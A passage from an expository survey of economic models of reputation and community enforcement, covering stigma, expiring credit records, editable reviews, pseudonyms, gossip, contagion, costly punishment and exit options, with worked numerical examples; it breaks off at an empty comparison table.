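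Like the coin toss in Bhaskar's gift-giving game, this gives people no reason of their own to treat good and bad partners differently. Awaya (2014), in *Community enforcement with observation costs*, points out that the result therefore fails if looking up a partner's past costs even a tiny amount, because people who are indifferent about what to do won't bother to look. Awaya proved that a folk theorem holds again if people can also exchange messages.

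Takahashi's equilibrium tolerates errors in people's actions and records. But according to Celiktemur's notes, if a small group defects by mistake, cooperation disappears if g is greater than ℓ, though it eventually recovers if g is less than ℓ.

### Seeing a few past actions

In practice, people often hear only one or two stories about a new partner. In *Observations on Cooperation*, Heller and Mohlin (2017) studied very patient people who see a small random sample of a partner's past. They assumed that a few people are committed to fixed behavior, whether or not it serves their interests. These few are enough to break both Takahashi's indifferent equilibrium and norms that spread defection from person to person.

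What can still work depends on what the sample shows:

| What people see of a partner's past | When full cooperation is possible |
|---|---|
| One of the partner's actions | g is less than ℓ and at most 1 |
| Two or more of the partner's actions | g is less than ℓ |
| Both people's actions in two or more meetings | g is less than (ℓ + 1)/2 |
| The partner's actions against cooperators only | In every prisoner's dilemma |

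When people see two or more of a partner's actions, they cooperate if none are defections and defect if at least two are. If exactly one is a defection, some cooperate and others defect, so a single bad report does not always lead to punishment. This limits the damage from an isolated lapse.

The last two rows are surprising because seeing both people's actions provides more information than seeing only how one's partner treated cooperators. Suppose Alice sees that Bob once defected against a cooperator. If g is large, deterring cheats requires people to punish a reported defection more than half the time. Bob is then more likely to be an ordinary person who had heard something bad about the cooperator than one of the few who are committed to defecting. Alice has more reason to expect Bob to defect against her if he defected against a defector. She will therefore punish people for defecting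 against defectors rather than against cooperators, which removes the incentive to refuse cheats.

If the record omits what Bob does to defectors, Alice judges him only by how he treats people who cooperate, so he can refuse to cooperate with defectors without affecting his reputation. The stigma in the two-meeting model works the same way, so it can support cooperation even when g is larger than ℓ. Clark and colleagues' folk theorem covers every prisoner's dilemma even when people see both players' actions, but it assumes that they see a partner's complete record, not a small sample.

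## How long a mark should last and who can remove it

In the two-meeting model, a stigma lasts for the rest of a person's life, which is only one more meeting. Many real records are less permanent. Credit bureaus delete old bankruptcies, restaurants pay customers to take down bad reviews, and sellers with poor ratings open new accounts. Those with bad records get a second chance, but cheating becomes less risky for everyone else and a clear record less informative.

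### Clearing marks at random

In the revised version of their paper, Li and Lukyanov let each new stigma disappear before the next meeting with probability ρ. This means a young person who betrays an honest partner loses a clear record, worth bq, only with probability 1 − ρ. More cheaters also reach old age with a clear record, so the young have less reason to trust a clear partner.

Even a little clearing has a large effect. With b = 1.5 and π = 0.4, their equations give:

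| Share of marks cleared, ρ | Strategic young who cooperate with clear partners | Meetings in which the young cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 55% |
| 5% | 29% | 48% |
| 10% | 17% | 41% |
| 15% | 4% | 34% |
| One in six | None | 32% |

Strategic cooperation disappears quickly because the expected loss from cheating is only slightly larger than the gain. If only honest young people reward a clear record, the record is worth 0.6, and the gain from betrayal is 0.5. Clearing one mark in six reduces a cheat's expected loss from 0.6 to 0.5, the same as the gain.

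Clearing slightly more than a tenth of marks is worse than keeping no record at all, which would leave the rate at 40 per cent. Once people no longer cooperate for strategic reasons, clearing more marks helps a little, because honest people then refuse fewer partners.

Li and Lukyanov prove that at any stable cutoff between 0 and 1, more clearing means less cooperation. At a tipping cutoff, more clearing makes full cooperation harder to reach. With b = 3 and π = 0.6, the tipping cutoff rises from 0.24 to 0.42 if 5 per cent of marks are cleared and to 0.76 if 10 per cent are. If more than one in nine marks are cleared, full strategic cooperation is no longer an equilibrium. In a population that cooperates fully, nobody has a mark to clear, so a promise of leniency seems harmless until people's expectations of each other fall.

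Forgiveness has little benefit in this model because everyone with a stigma has betrayed someone deliberately and will defect in their one remaining meeting.

### Records that expire on a fixed date

People with many meetings ahead of them may deserve another chance, especially if they got their mark by accident. In *Community Enforcement of Trust*, Bhaskar and Thomas (2018) studied long-lived borrowers who meet a new lender each period. A lender gains 1 from a loan if the borrower means to repay and loses ℓ if the borrower means to default. The borrower gets 1 by repaying and 1 + g by defaulting on purpose. Sometimes a borrower cannot repay, and nobody else can tell this from a deliberate default. Credit records go back only K periods.

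In the main example, g is 2, the discount factor is 0.9, and one borrower in ten is unable to repay. Refusing a defaulter credit for three periods would lower their future payoffs by 1.76, which is less than g. Refusing it for four would lower them by 2.13, so deterring deliberate default takes four periods.

Letting lenders see everything that happened in the last four periods can weaken the punishment for default, because they will lend to some borrowers who are supposed to be excluded. Suppose Emma defaulted exactly four periods ago. Her record will be clean in the next period if she repays a loan now, and another default would exclude her for four periods. She has the same incentives as a borrower with a clean record, so she will repay. A lender who sees the date of her default knows this and gives her a loan.

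Exclusion now lasts only three periods. A borrower whose default is three periods old can therefore expect credit in the next period, so she too will behave like someone with a clean record, and lenders will lend to her. The same reasoning then shortens the punishment further, until it no longer deters anyone and lending stops. Bhaskar and Thomas prove that with full information about a limited past, the only purifiable equilibrium has no lending, however long the record goes back.

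Lenders can pick out the defaulters who have become trustworthy again. Each lender profits by lending to them, although lenders as a group depend on defaulters being punished. The stigma model avoids this problem because a marked partner is certain to defect, so nobody is tempted to trust them.

### Hiding the date of a default

Less information can restore lending. Suppose the record says only "bad" if the borrower defaulted at any time in the last four periods, and "good" otherwise. Borrowers with a bad record know how long they still have to wait, and this determines how they would treat a lender who trusted them:

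| Periods until the record is good again | Future loss from another default | What the borrower does with a loan (g = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.45 | Defaults |
| 3 | 0.95 | Defaults |
| 2 | 1.51 | Defaults |
| 1 | 2.13 | Repays |

Someone who has just defaulted has little to lose by doing it again, because most of their exclusion is still to come. Someone near the end of their exclusion would have to start it over. Since lenders can't tell these borrowers apart, they expect only one in four to repay. If ℓ is above 1/3, lending to someone with a bad record is then unprofitable, so lenders keep excluding them. The bad record mixes bad risks with good ones, much as a clear record in the stigma model mixes strategic people with honest ones. Here the mixing helps, because it stops lenders from forgiving too early.

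If ℓ is below 1/3, a one-in-four chance of repayment is enough to make lending worthwhile. A longer record is one remedy, but at ℓ = 0.315 it would have to cover 30 periods, and only a quarter of borrowers would have a good record at any time.

Occasional loans to people with bad records work better. If lenders make such loans 2.8 per cent of the time, most recipients default again and restart their exclusion. Recent defaulters then make up more of the group with bad records, which makes lending to that group just unattractive enough that lenders are indifferent between lending and refusing. The record needs to cover only four periods, and 70 per cent of borrowers have a good record. This equilibrium is purifiable, unlike the coin toss in Bhaskar's gift-giving game.

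With this remedy, the equilibrium at ℓ = 0.1 holds only if even borrowers with good records default on purpose more than half the time. Borrowers do slightly better than before, but the average lender's payoff falls to 0.08, from 0.71 when four-period exclusion works without random loans.

Bhaskar and Thomas also consider giving a good record to anyone with two recent defaults. Borrowers with one default would then be eager to default again, so no lender would trust them. This works in theory, but a borrower might bribe a lender to make a loan so that he can default a second time. Requiring borrowers to go to some slight trouble to apply for loans is more practical. Among people with bad records, those who plan to default have the most to gain from a loan, so lenders treat an application from this group as a sign that the applicant may default.

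### When forgetting helps

Letting marks expire has a clear advantage when they can result from accidents. In Bhaskar and Thomas's example, a borrower with a good record can expect an average payoff of 0.76 per period if exclusion lasts four periods, but only 0.53 if it is permanent, because every borrower is eventually unable to repay.

Elul and Gottardi (2014), in *Bankruptcy*, show that forgetting a default can also improve people's behavior afterwards. In their model, some entrepreneurs run safe projects that always succeed, while others run risky ones. In one example, a project needs a loan of 1 and yields 3 if it succeeds. If the entrepreneur makes an effort, at a personal cost of 0.15, a risky project succeeds 43 per cent of the time. Otherwise, it succeeds one third of the time.

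Safe projects never fail, so a failure shows that the entrepreneur is risky. A lender who knows this must ask for at least 2.33 back to break even, which leaves the entrepreneur 0.67 after a success. The extra chance of success from effort is then worth only about 0.06 to the entrepreneur, much less than the effort costs. Without effort, the project yields slightly less than the loan on average, so nobody lends.

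If the lender doesn't know about the failure, the entrepreneur can borrow on almost the same terms as safe borrowers. When most borrowers are safe, the repayment is close to 1 and effort is worth up to 0.19 to the entrepreneur, who therefore makes the effort. The project then creates an average surplus of 0.14 that would otherwise be lost. Cancelling the old debt alone would not achieve this, because lenders would still know that the borrower was risky.

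Forgetting also does some harm, since an entrepreneur who expects lenders to forget a failure has less reason to prevent it. In this example the benefit is larger, and the best policy erases most failures as long as more than 8.4 per cent of entrepreneurs are safe. When effort is so burdensome that risky entrepreneurs never make it, erasing failures only leads lenders to finance more bad projects. Individual lenders would never agree to ignore a default, so Elul and Gottardi conclude that regulation has to require forgetting.

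*Memory and Markets* (Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo, 2021) examines a market where information about sellers goes out of date because they can change from good to bad and back, for example when the management changes. Suppose a good product is worth 2 to buyers, a bad one is worth nothing, and either costs the seller 1. If only 40 per cent of sellers are good, a product from an unknown seller is worth 0.8 on average, which is less than it costs the seller.

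After a bad review, the chance that a seller is good gradually recovers towards 40 per cent but never exceeds it. Buyers will therefore never pay enough for that seller to trade again and get a better review. Every good seller eventually turns bad and gets a bad review, so a permanent record slowly drives everyone out of the market.

For such a market to survive, the record must erase good reviews quickly and keep bad ones for a long time, though not forever. The sellers without reviews then include those who were recently good but not those who were recently bad. This makes a seller without reviews worth trying, and each sale produces new information.

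Elul and Gottardi recommend erasing failures and keeping successes. In their model people never change type, so a long series of successes remains good evidence that someone is safe. Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo find that this policy would destroy the market when types change and average quality is low.

The argument for clearing marks therefore depends on whether a mark can result from bad luck. If it can only result from misconduct, as in the stigma model, clearing it mainly rewards cheats. Likewise, in Elul and Gottardi's model, forgetting would never help if effort guaranteed success, because a default could then no longer be bad luck. The number of remaining meetings matters too. A borrower with decades ahead can create a lot of value after a second chance, while a strategic person with one meeting left will only exploit someone.

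### What happens when a bankruptcy disappears

According to Elul and Gottardi, US law lets credit bureaus report a bankruptcy for up to ten years and other negative information for up to seven. When Congress debated these limits around 1970, supporters said people needed a fresh start and old information was less reliable. Opponents said the limits would discourage repayment and make honest borrowers subsidize dishonest ones.

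Of the 113 countries with credit bureaus in January 2007, over 90 per cent restricted how long bureaus could report defaults. *Memory and Screening*, a study of these rules, found periods ranging from three years in Germany, Italy and Sweden to fourteen in Canada and fifteen in Greece, though the rules may have changed since then.

Because US bureaus delete bankruptcies on a date fixed by law, researchers can observe what happens when lenders know less about someone whose circumstances have hardly changed. Musto (2004), in *What Happens When Information Leaves a Market*, found that people's credit scores rose after the deletion and that they obtained more credit cards with higher limits. Elul and Gottardi report that, for people with few other problems on their record, scores rose by 19 per cent and card limits by $1,800. These people later fell behind on payments more often than their new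 scores predicted. The bankruptcy still helped predict missed payments after ten years, so deleting it made a clean record less reliable.

Credit bureaus delete different people's bankruptcies at different times, so Dobbie and colleagues, in *Bad Credit No Problem*, could compare changes among people whose bankruptcy had just disappeared with changes among people whose bankruptcy was still visible. Credit limits and borrowing rose substantially after the deletion. Bhaskar and Thomas report that the immediate improvement in credit scores was equivalent to a fall of three percentage points in the risk of default, from 32 per cent. They add that Gross, Notowidigdo and Wang (2016) also found a large jump in scores and access to credit, and they argue that such a sudden change must come from the missing information, since people's behavior is unlikely to improve overnight.

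Dobbie and colleagues also linked bankruptcy records to tax data and found that hiding a bankruptcy had no effect on employment or earnings. They explain that a hidden bankruptcy predicts trouble with credit but does not predict how someone will do at work. In Sweden, by contrast, Bos and Liberman found in *The Labor Market Impacts of Credit Market Information* that people were more likely to have a job and earned more when a policy change removed their defaults from the public record earlier. Employers in the two countries may use credit information differently, but neither result tests this directly.

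These studies follow people who have already defaulted, so they can't show whether the prospect of a clean record leads others to default. A Swedish study comes closer to answering this. Elul and Gottardi report that Bos and Nakamura (2013) found that after Sweden shortened its reporting period, defaults rose and people with poor records faced stricter terms, but lending increased overall. This fits a model in which forgetting past defaults weakens deterrence but can still be worthwhile.

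### Records that people can edit

In the cases so far, the law or a bureau has decided which marks disappear. Pei models people who can remove their own. Each meeting in a very large population produces a signal about what a player did, and before the next meeting the player can erase any signals from their own record. New partners see only the remaining signals, not the player's age or what was erased. Pei's example is restaurants that bribe customers to remove bad Yelp reviews. The result still holds if each removal has a small price, such as a gift card.

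If the record contained only bad marks, as in the stigma model, the ability to erase them would end strategic cooperation at once, because everyone would erase their own stigma, which is the same as clearing all marks. A record of good conduct is harder to fake, because people who can only erase signals can't invent good ones, so one might expect people to cooperate to collect them.

Pei proves that people who can erase entries from their own records almost never cooperate if they live long enough. A player can always keep their current record by erasing whatever happens next, so the record's value never falls. Cooperating is worthwhile only if it makes the record more valuable, and there is a limit to how valuable a record can become.

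With g = 2, ℓ = 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.9, for example, cooperating means giving up at least 0.5 now, so a player will do it only if it raises future payoffs by at least 0.56. Those payoffs cannot exceed 30, what a player would get by exploiting a cooperator in every meeting. Even a player who lived forever would therefore cooperate no more than 54 times on average. If the expected life is 10,000 meetings, people cooperate in at most about half a per cent of them.

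When lives are shorter, some cooperation is possible if g is larger than ℓ, records are accurate and people are patient enough. Pei's equilibrium divides the population into juniors, who have no good signal, and seniors, who have at least one. Seniors always defect. Juniors cooperate with seniors and sometimes with each other, and they become seniors after one recorded act of cooperation.

Suppose again that g = 2 and ℓ = 0.5, but that the discount factor is 0.95 and people live for five meetings on average. About 23 per cent of people are then juniors, and 19 per cent of all choices are cooperative. If people lived for 100 meetings on average, only about 1 per cent would be juniors. With so few juniors to exploit, becoming a senior would be worth about 0.48. That is less than the 0.5 a junior loses by cooperating with a senior, so the arrangement would collapse.

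This norm works only if g is larger than ℓ, because seniors defect. A junior gives up ℓ by cooperating with a defector and g by cooperating with a cooperator, so when g is larger, juniors are more willing to cooperate with seniors than with each other. If g is at most ℓ, juniors are at least as willing to cooperate with each other as with seniors, so seniority brings no advantage and nobody wants to earn it.

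For first-order records that nobody can edit, the condition is the other way round. Pei also considered people who can add signals, for instance by writing fake good reviews, but can't remove any:

| Who can change a first-order record | g smaller than ℓ | g larger than ℓ |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Cooperation is often possible | No cooperation |
| Players can erase signals | No cooperation | Some, if lives are neither too short nor too long |
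| Players can add signals, and records contain errors | Some, if lives are neither too short nor too long | No cooperation |

When g and ℓ are equal, none of these records supports cooperation. (The first row refers to strict equilibria and the others to purifiable ones.)

A platform could try to increase cooperation by wiping the records of randomly chosen users. This shortens the effective life of a record and keeps more juniors in the population, but Pei shows that it can't bring about full cooperation. If users can also add signals, they will restore what the platform erased.

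### New names

Opening a new account is a cruder way to escape a bad record, because it also discards the good signals. Friedman and Resnick (2001) studied easily replaced pseudonyms in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. If anyone can start again under a new name, a community can't treat a cheat worse than a newcomer, so it has to treat newcomers badly to deter cheating.

How badly newcomers fare depends on the gain from cheating. If that gain is 2 and the weight on the next meeting is 0.855, as in the earlier example of a trader with an expected life of ten meetings, then starting again under a new name must lower a trader's payoff by at least 2/0.855, or about 2.3, to deter cheating. A newcomer who could cooperate with everyone from the start would get about 6.9 over a lifetime, so newcomers must give up about a third of that to prove they are not cheats using new names.

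Newcomers can earn trust by letting established members exploit them for a while, as the juniors do in Pei's model. Friedman and Resnick found that, with many players and occasional mistakes, no other equilibrium supports much more cooperation than this. A community could instead charge an entry fee and trust newcomers immediately, but the fee would keep out people who expect to gain little from trading. It could also give each person one free pseudonym that they can't replace, so that their record follows them even if their real name stays secret.

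The stigma model assumes that people cannot change their names. If an old person with a stigma could clear their record by taking a new name, strategic young people would have no reason to cooperate.

### False accusations and gossip

Records can also contain marks that people don't deserve. Some may come from honest mistakes, but a rival may also invent a complaint, or a customer may threaten to write one unless they get a refund.

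For a strategic young person in the stigma model, false accusations have much the same effect as clearing marks. Both reduce the deterrent to cheating, which is the difference between the chance of a clear record after cooperating and the chance after betraying an honest partner. If one cooperator in ten gets a false stigma and one real stigma in ten disappears, this difference falls from 100 to 80 percentage points. With b = 1.5 and π = 0.4, strategic young people cooperate only if the difference is above 83 points. Either fault alone would leave it at 90, so the norm could survive, but the two together end strategic cooperation.

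Accusations are hard to check when each concerns a private meeting between two people. Kandori assumed that an institution checks them and assigns the right labels. Jindani (2019), in *Community enforcement using modal actions*, notes that Kandori considered the source of this information perhaps the most important question he had left open.

Jindani's answer assumes a town where everyone deals with at least three people in each period. If Bob refuses to deal with Carol, he was probably justified if everyone else she meets also refuses her, and probably in the wrong if they all treat her normally. People only need to know whether someone recently acted differently from most others in the same position. In Jindani's prisoner's dilemma example, looking back one period is enough. Neighbours exchange this kind of information anyway, and they can compare what they hear from several people.

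Gossip can still fail if people have too little reason to believe it. Suppose nobody misbehaves in equilibrium but people sometimes misperceive what others do. Anyone who notices an apparent offense will assume that they were mistaken and that nobody else saw it, so they will do nothing and a real offender will go unpunished. Jindani shows that the norm works if some people occasionally break it and misperceptions are rare in comparison. A report of an offense is then more likely to be true, and people have a reason to act on it.

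This model leaves out deliberate lies. Comparing several people's accounts can expose a single liar, but not a group of rivals who tell the same story.

### A judge who keeps the records

Some communities have paid someone to hear complaints and keep the records. Milgrom, North and Weingast built a model of this arrangement based on the private judges who settled disputes between merchants at medieval trade fairs. Before a deal, each trader can pay the judge to find out whether the other has failed to pay damages. If one then cheats the other, the victim can pay to file a complaint. The judge investigates and may award damages but cannot collect them, so the only sanction is to record that the cheat has not paid.

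This gives everyone a reason to do their part. Traders pay for information because the judge hears complaints only from those who asked before the deal, so anyone who doesn't ask is an easy victim. Cheated traders complain because they can expect compensation. Cheats pay the damages because otherwise nobody will trade with them again.

Suppose the gain from cheating is 2, the weight on the next meeting is 0.855, and each inquiry costs 0.1. A trader in good standing can then expect 0.9 from each future deal, or 5.3 in total after discounting. Traders will pay damages of up to 5.3 to keep their good standing, and damages above 2 make cheating unprofitable. The judge could charge up to 0.66 per inquiry before good standing became worth less than the 2 needed to deter cheating. If damages also cover the victim's cost of complaining, nobody cheats and the judge never has to record an unpaid debt.

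Under this system, offenders can avoid a mark by compensating the victim. Unlike random clearing, this option doesn't make cheating more attractive, because the damages are larger than the gain from cheating. Compensation also gives victims a reason to report, which the old people in the stigma model lack.

The system depends on an honest judge. A corrupt one could take a bribe to hide an unpaid debt, or extort money from a trader by threatening to invent one. The judge has some reason to stay honest, because traders who discover the corruption will stop paying fees for information on all their later deals. But this works only if traders can recognize a false report and tell others about it.

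## Stigma compared with direct reciprocity, contagion and costly punishment

A stigma deters cheating because a third person acts on it. A community can also leave the response to the victim, let distrust spread from person to person without any record, or rely on people who will punish a cheat even at a loss to themselves. These mechanisms differ in what people have to know, how patient they must be, who bears the burden of punishing and how much harm a mistake does.

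### A fixed pair

Suppose the same two people play the prisoner's dilemma indefinitely. Both cooperate until one of them defects, and after that both defect forever. Someone who always cooperates gets 1 in every meeting, worth 1/(1 − δ) in total. Someone who cheats gets 1 + g now and nothing afterwards. Cooperation is therefore worthwhile if δ/(1 − δ) is at least g, or equivalently if

δ ≥ g/(1 + g).

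When g is 2, δ must be at least two thirds. Neither player needs any information beyond their own experience. Punishing requires no sacrifice within a meeting, but it ends the relationship, so the victim loses as many future payoffs as the cheat. Both would be better off resuming cooperation, and if they expect to do so, the threat of punishment does not deter cheating. By contrast, a stranger who refuses to trust someone with a stigma has no relationship to save.

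The same condition on δ is necessary for strategic cooperation in Li and Lukyanov's two-meeting stigma model. A strategic young person who cheats an honest partner gains g now and loses a chance to exploit someone in old age. That chance is worth at most 1 + g, so cheating is unprofitable only if δ(1 + g) is at least g. In a fixed pair, the cheater instead loses an endless stream of cooperation worth 1/(1 − δ), which equals 1 + g at the threshold. The condition is also sufficient for a fixed pair, but not in the stigma model, where the young must also expect enough honest partners now and enough cooperation later.

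Accidents do limited harm in a fixed pair. In Fudenberg and Wolitzky's model, joint efforts succeed with probability p. Two sufficiently patient partners can forgive most failures and achieve up to 1 − g(1 − p)/p of the payoff from full cooperation, which is 94 per cent when p = 0.9 and g = 0.5.

### When partners change

Direct reciprocity becomes much weaker when people keep changing partners. Suppose N people meet in random pairs and recognize each other, but only the victim retaliates. A cheat then loses 1 only when the same partner comes up again, which happens in each period with probability 1/(N − 1). Cooperation requires

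δ/((1 − δ)(N − 1)) ≥ g.

The left side is the discounted number of future meetings with the same partner. With N = 100 and δ = 0.95, it is 19/99, so the victim's retaliation can deter cheating only if g is at most 0.19. If every later partner sees an accurate label and refuses to cooperate with the cheat, g can be as high as 19, regardless of group size.

If only the victim retaliated, a group of 100 would need a discount factor of about 0.995 to deter a member from defecting for a gain of 2. At a discount factor of 0.95, the group could have at most ten members.

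### How contagion works

A victim who cannot recognize the cheat can still respond by treating everyone worse. Under the norm in Kandori's example, anyone who meets a defector defects against all later partners, so defection spreads until it reaches the cheat. Economists call this contagion, and it requires neither records nor names.

Contagion is fast because the number of defectors roughly doubles in each period at first. In a group of 100, about half will have turned by the sixth period after the offense and almost everyone by the ninth. Tracking the average number of defectors gives the largest gain g that each kind of response can deter when δ = 0.95:

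| Who responds to cheating | 100 people | 1,000 people | 1,000,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the victim | 0.19 | 0.019 | 0.00002 |
| Everyone, through contagion | 2.6 | 1.6 | 0.58 |
| Everyone, using accurate labels | 19 | 19 | 19 |

Contagion weakens slowly as the population grows, because the time defection takes to spread depends on the logarithm of the population size, N. It fails in an infinite population because only finitely many people have defected after any finite number of periods.

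Contagion would also fail in the two-meeting stigma model, even in a small town, because the victim has no more meetings in which to retaliate or pass the distrust on.

### Whether victims will spread distrust

Contagion depends on victims treating innocent people badly, which may not be in their interest. In a group of four very patient people with g = ℓ = 0.1, someone who has just become the first victim of cheating can expect a total of 1.1 before all cooperation ends by defecting against everybody from then on. Cooperating until everyone else has started defecting raises the expected total to 1.35, because cooperation lasts a little longer. The victim would prefer to defect only if ℓ were above about 0.53, because the victim would then lose more by cooperating with defectors.

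Kandori's theorem has a similar condition. Pei (2023) explains in *Community Enforcement Models with Complete Information* that permanent contagion is credible if the exploitation loss is large enough, given g and the population size.

Ellison removed this condition in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching* (1994) by making the punishment milder. After each period, a public random signal may trigger an amnesty, and everyone then returns to cooperation. In the four-person example, suppose that δ is 0.95 and the probability of an amnesty after each period is 78 per cent. A potential cheat is then almost indifferent about starting an outbreak, while a victim is strictly better off defecting until the amnesty.

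A potential cheat and a victim have different incentives because each additional defector matters less when others are already spreading distrust. The cheat would start an outbreak that might otherwise never happen, whereas the victim would only speed up one that has already begun. Ellison also showed that very patient people can sustain cooperation without the public signal if they divide the game into separate threads.

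The amnesty also limits the harm from mistakes. Under permanent contagion, a single mistake eventually ends all cooperation. If one choice in a thousand goes wrong, a group of 100 will make a mistake about every ten periods. With an amnesty, outbreaks of defection are short, so rare mistakes do little damage in a group of a given size.

Deb, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020) proved a folk theorem for anonymous groups that covers many games besides the prisoner's dilemma. Some of their equilibria reward or punish particular people even though players cannot identify their partners. In Wolitzky's example, the norm is for one person to defect for a long block of periods while everyone else cooperates. If a second person also defects, the others can eventually tell because they meet more defections than one defector would produce.

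### A few people who never cooperate

These results assume that everyone is rational and knows that everyone else is. Ellison warned that contagion would fail if even one "crazy" player always defected. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020) turn this warning into an anti-folk theorem in *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel*. In their model, each person independently has a small chance ε of always defecting, and nobody can recognize a partner. As the population grows, the average payoff in every Nash equilibrium approaches the payoff from mutual defection, however patient people are.

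The argument depends on how little one person's conduct stands out. Suppose that on average 1 per cent of a population of 10,000 always defect. The actual number could easily be 90 or 110 rather than 100. If a rational person decides always to defect, the group behaves exactly as it would with one more committed defector. Since 100 and 101 defectors are almost equally likely, the others cannot respond strongly to the difference. A person who always defects therefore gains in meeting after meeting and loses very little future cooperation, so rational people will hardly ever cooperate.

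An earlier version, *Do a Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel?* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2020), shows that a rational person's average payoff is at most (1 + g)/min(g, ℓ) times the probability of the most likely number of committed defectors. With g = ℓ = 1 and ε = 1 per cent, this bound is 0.74 in a group of 100, 0.08 in a group of 10,000 and 0.008 in a group of a million.

Cooperation suffers because people don't know how many others always defect. Sugaya and Wolitzky expect that patient people could cooperate if they knew the exact number, even a fairly large one, because they would then notice a single extra defector.

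A population can also protect itself by splitting into smaller groups. Suppose each person has a probability ε of being a committed defector. If the gains from trade grow in proportion to the size of a group, the best size under contagion is about 1/ε, or 100 people when ε is 1 per cent. A group of that size has only a 37 per cent chance of containing no committed defector. The risk of contagion therefore gives even patient people a reason to trade only within small groups, a practice that theorists more often explain by impatience.

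### Recognizing partners and talking about them

People who recognize their partners can use direct reciprocity, which works if (1 − δ)N is small, so that each pair meets often. *Communication and Community Enforcement* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2020) proves that when (1 − δ)N is large, cooperation again disappears if some people always defect and partners cannot talk. (An earlier version proved this only when (1 − δ)√N is large.) Since 1/(1 − δ) is roughly the number of future meetings that matter to a person, cooperation fails when the population N is much larger than that number.

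The group has to single out individual offenders, which is difficult because each meeting reveals only one bit of information, whether the partner cooperated, while keeping track of N people takes on the order of N bits. With δ = 0.99, only about the next 100 meetings matter much. In a population of 10,000, a cheat would have enjoyed most of the gain long before enough people knew whom to punish.

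Gossip solves this problem. If partners can talk before they act, and each shares a blacklist of people who have cheated, news about everyone can spread exponentially fast, and cooperation is possible when (1 − δ) log N is small. In the same population, (1 − δ)N is 100 but (1 − δ) log N is 0.09. Blacklists alone give people almost, but not exactly, the right incentives, so Sugaya and Wolitzky needed a more complicated norm to make them exactly right. In any such norm, a conversation must be able to cover the reputations of a substantial part of the population.

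A stigma needs only one bit because it describes the person the observer is about to meet. Wolitzky notes that such information falls outside the anti-folk theorem and can sometimes support cooperation even in an infinite population. Cooperation in the stigma model can also withstand many defectors, since every strategic old person defects.

Gossip has its own weakness, since people can threaten to give a bad report for personal gain. *The Use and Misuse of Coordinated Punishments* (Barron and Guo, 2021) studies an employer who deals with a series of workers who talk to each other. A worker can shirk and then demand pay by threatening to tell the others that the employer cheated. Such threats can destroy cooperation completely, although investigating the workers' effort can help restore it.

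### Paying to punish

Stigma, direct reciprocity and contagion all punish by withdrawing cooperation. Costly punishment instead means giving something up to make an offender worse off, for example by confronting the person or damaging their property. If a villager can give up 1 to take 3 from a cheat, the threat outweighs a gain of 2 from cheating. Unlike stigma, it can deter someone even in the last meeting of their life, as long as the punisher acts before the offender leaves.

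Costly punishment requires someone to make a sacrifice to punish a cheat. Every villager benefits when cheats expect to be punished, but each would rather leave the punishing to a neighbour. This is the second-order free-rider problem. The villagers could punish anyone who fails to punish, but that also requires a sacrifice, so the same problem returns. A good reputation for punishing might make up for the sacrifice, provided that the record shows who had a duty to punish and whether they did.

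In *Creating and Enforcing Norms, with Special Reference to Sanctions*, Posner and Rasmusen list informational sanctions separately from costly ones. The stigma in Li and Lukyanov's model is an informational sanction, because the next partner punishes out of self-interest.

Robert Boyd, Samuel Bowles and Herbert Gintis explain costly punishment by social preferences. They argue that many people care about fairness and will accept a loss to punish a cheat, even if they never get anything back. This is known as strong reciprocity. Nicolas Baumard and Francesco Guala doubt that it holds real communities together, and they put more weight on avoiding cheats and finding better partners. In *Reciprocity, weak or strong?*, Guala (2012) calls the alternative weak reciprocity. It relies on the benefits of long-term cooperation and on ways to deter free riders that require little sacrifice.

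Guala found no evidence that costly punishment enforces cooperation in the small egalitarian societies that anthropologists study. He adds that historians typically find institutions that coordinate punishment, make it less burdensome for those who punish, and lengthen people's time horizons. The private judge at a medieval fair fits this description.

A lack of observed punishment is not conclusive, because people rarely have to carry out a threat that works. But someone must be willing to carry it out when it fails, and that willingness has to come from social preferences. People who want to punish may also choose a response that burdens them less. According to *Gossip as an effective and low-cost form of punishment*, a commentary on Guala's article, anger at a cheat is more likely to come out as gossip, ridicule or ostracism. If so, Boyd, Bowles and Gintis may be right about what people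 feel, and Baumard and Guala may be right about how communities usually enforce their norms.

### Refusing to deal

Avoidance also removes the main weakness of a first-order record, on which punishing a cheat looks the same as cheating. Suppose that people can refuse to deal, that refusal gives both partners 0, and that it does not count as a defection. Someone with a clear record then has these options:

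| | Clear partner, who cooperates | Marked partner, who would defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 1, record stays clear | −ℓ, record stays clear |
| **Defect** | 1 + g, mark | 0, mark |
| **Refuse** | 0, record stays clear | 0, record stays clear |

Refusing is the best response to a marked partner because it avoids both the loss and the mark. With a clear partner, refusing gives up a payoff of 1 and gains nothing, so nobody is tempted to refuse. People cooperate as long as a clear record is worth more than g, and the size of ℓ no longer matters.

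In the earlier example with a 2 per cent error rate, only 25 per cent of people had clear records, and the norm needed g to be below 0.24 and ℓ above it. If people can refuse to deal, 93 per cent have clear records, the same share as with a second-order record. The norm then deters defection for any g up to about 3.4, whatever ℓ is.

Fudenberg and Wolitzky found a related effect when the record shows only whether past dealings succeeded. Without an exit option, every meeting with an excluded person counts as a failure and may lead to the exclusion of an innocent partner. If people can avoid such meetings, only their own accidents count against them. When joint efforts succeed 90 per cent of the time and lives are long, the best average payoffs, as a share of the payoff from full cooperation, are:

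| Gain from cheating, g | Fixed pair | Community without exit | Community with exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 98% | 94% | 96% |
| 0.5 | 94% | 69% | 89% |
| 2 | 78% | 0% | 60% |

The community figures rest on the assumption that two partners never punish each other when both would rather cooperate. A community with an exit option still does worse than a fixed pair, because people in good standing keep meeting partners they have to refuse.

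An exit option can sustain some cooperation even among anonymous players. Beraldo and Sugden (2015) assume that the payoff from mutual cooperation varies at random and sometimes exceeds the payoff from cheating. Because people can stay out, cheating doesn't become too common for cooperation to survive.

A cheat can also benefit from leaving, by taking the gain and moving on to someone new. But if some people always defect, a cheat who leaves a good partner risks meeting one of them. Ghosh and Ray showed in 1996 that this risk can make people treat their current partner better, so committed defectors may support cooperation in lasting relationships even though they destroy cooperation sustained by contagion.

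### Choosing a mechanism

| Mechanism | What people must know | Patience needed | Who bears the burden of punishing | What one error does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
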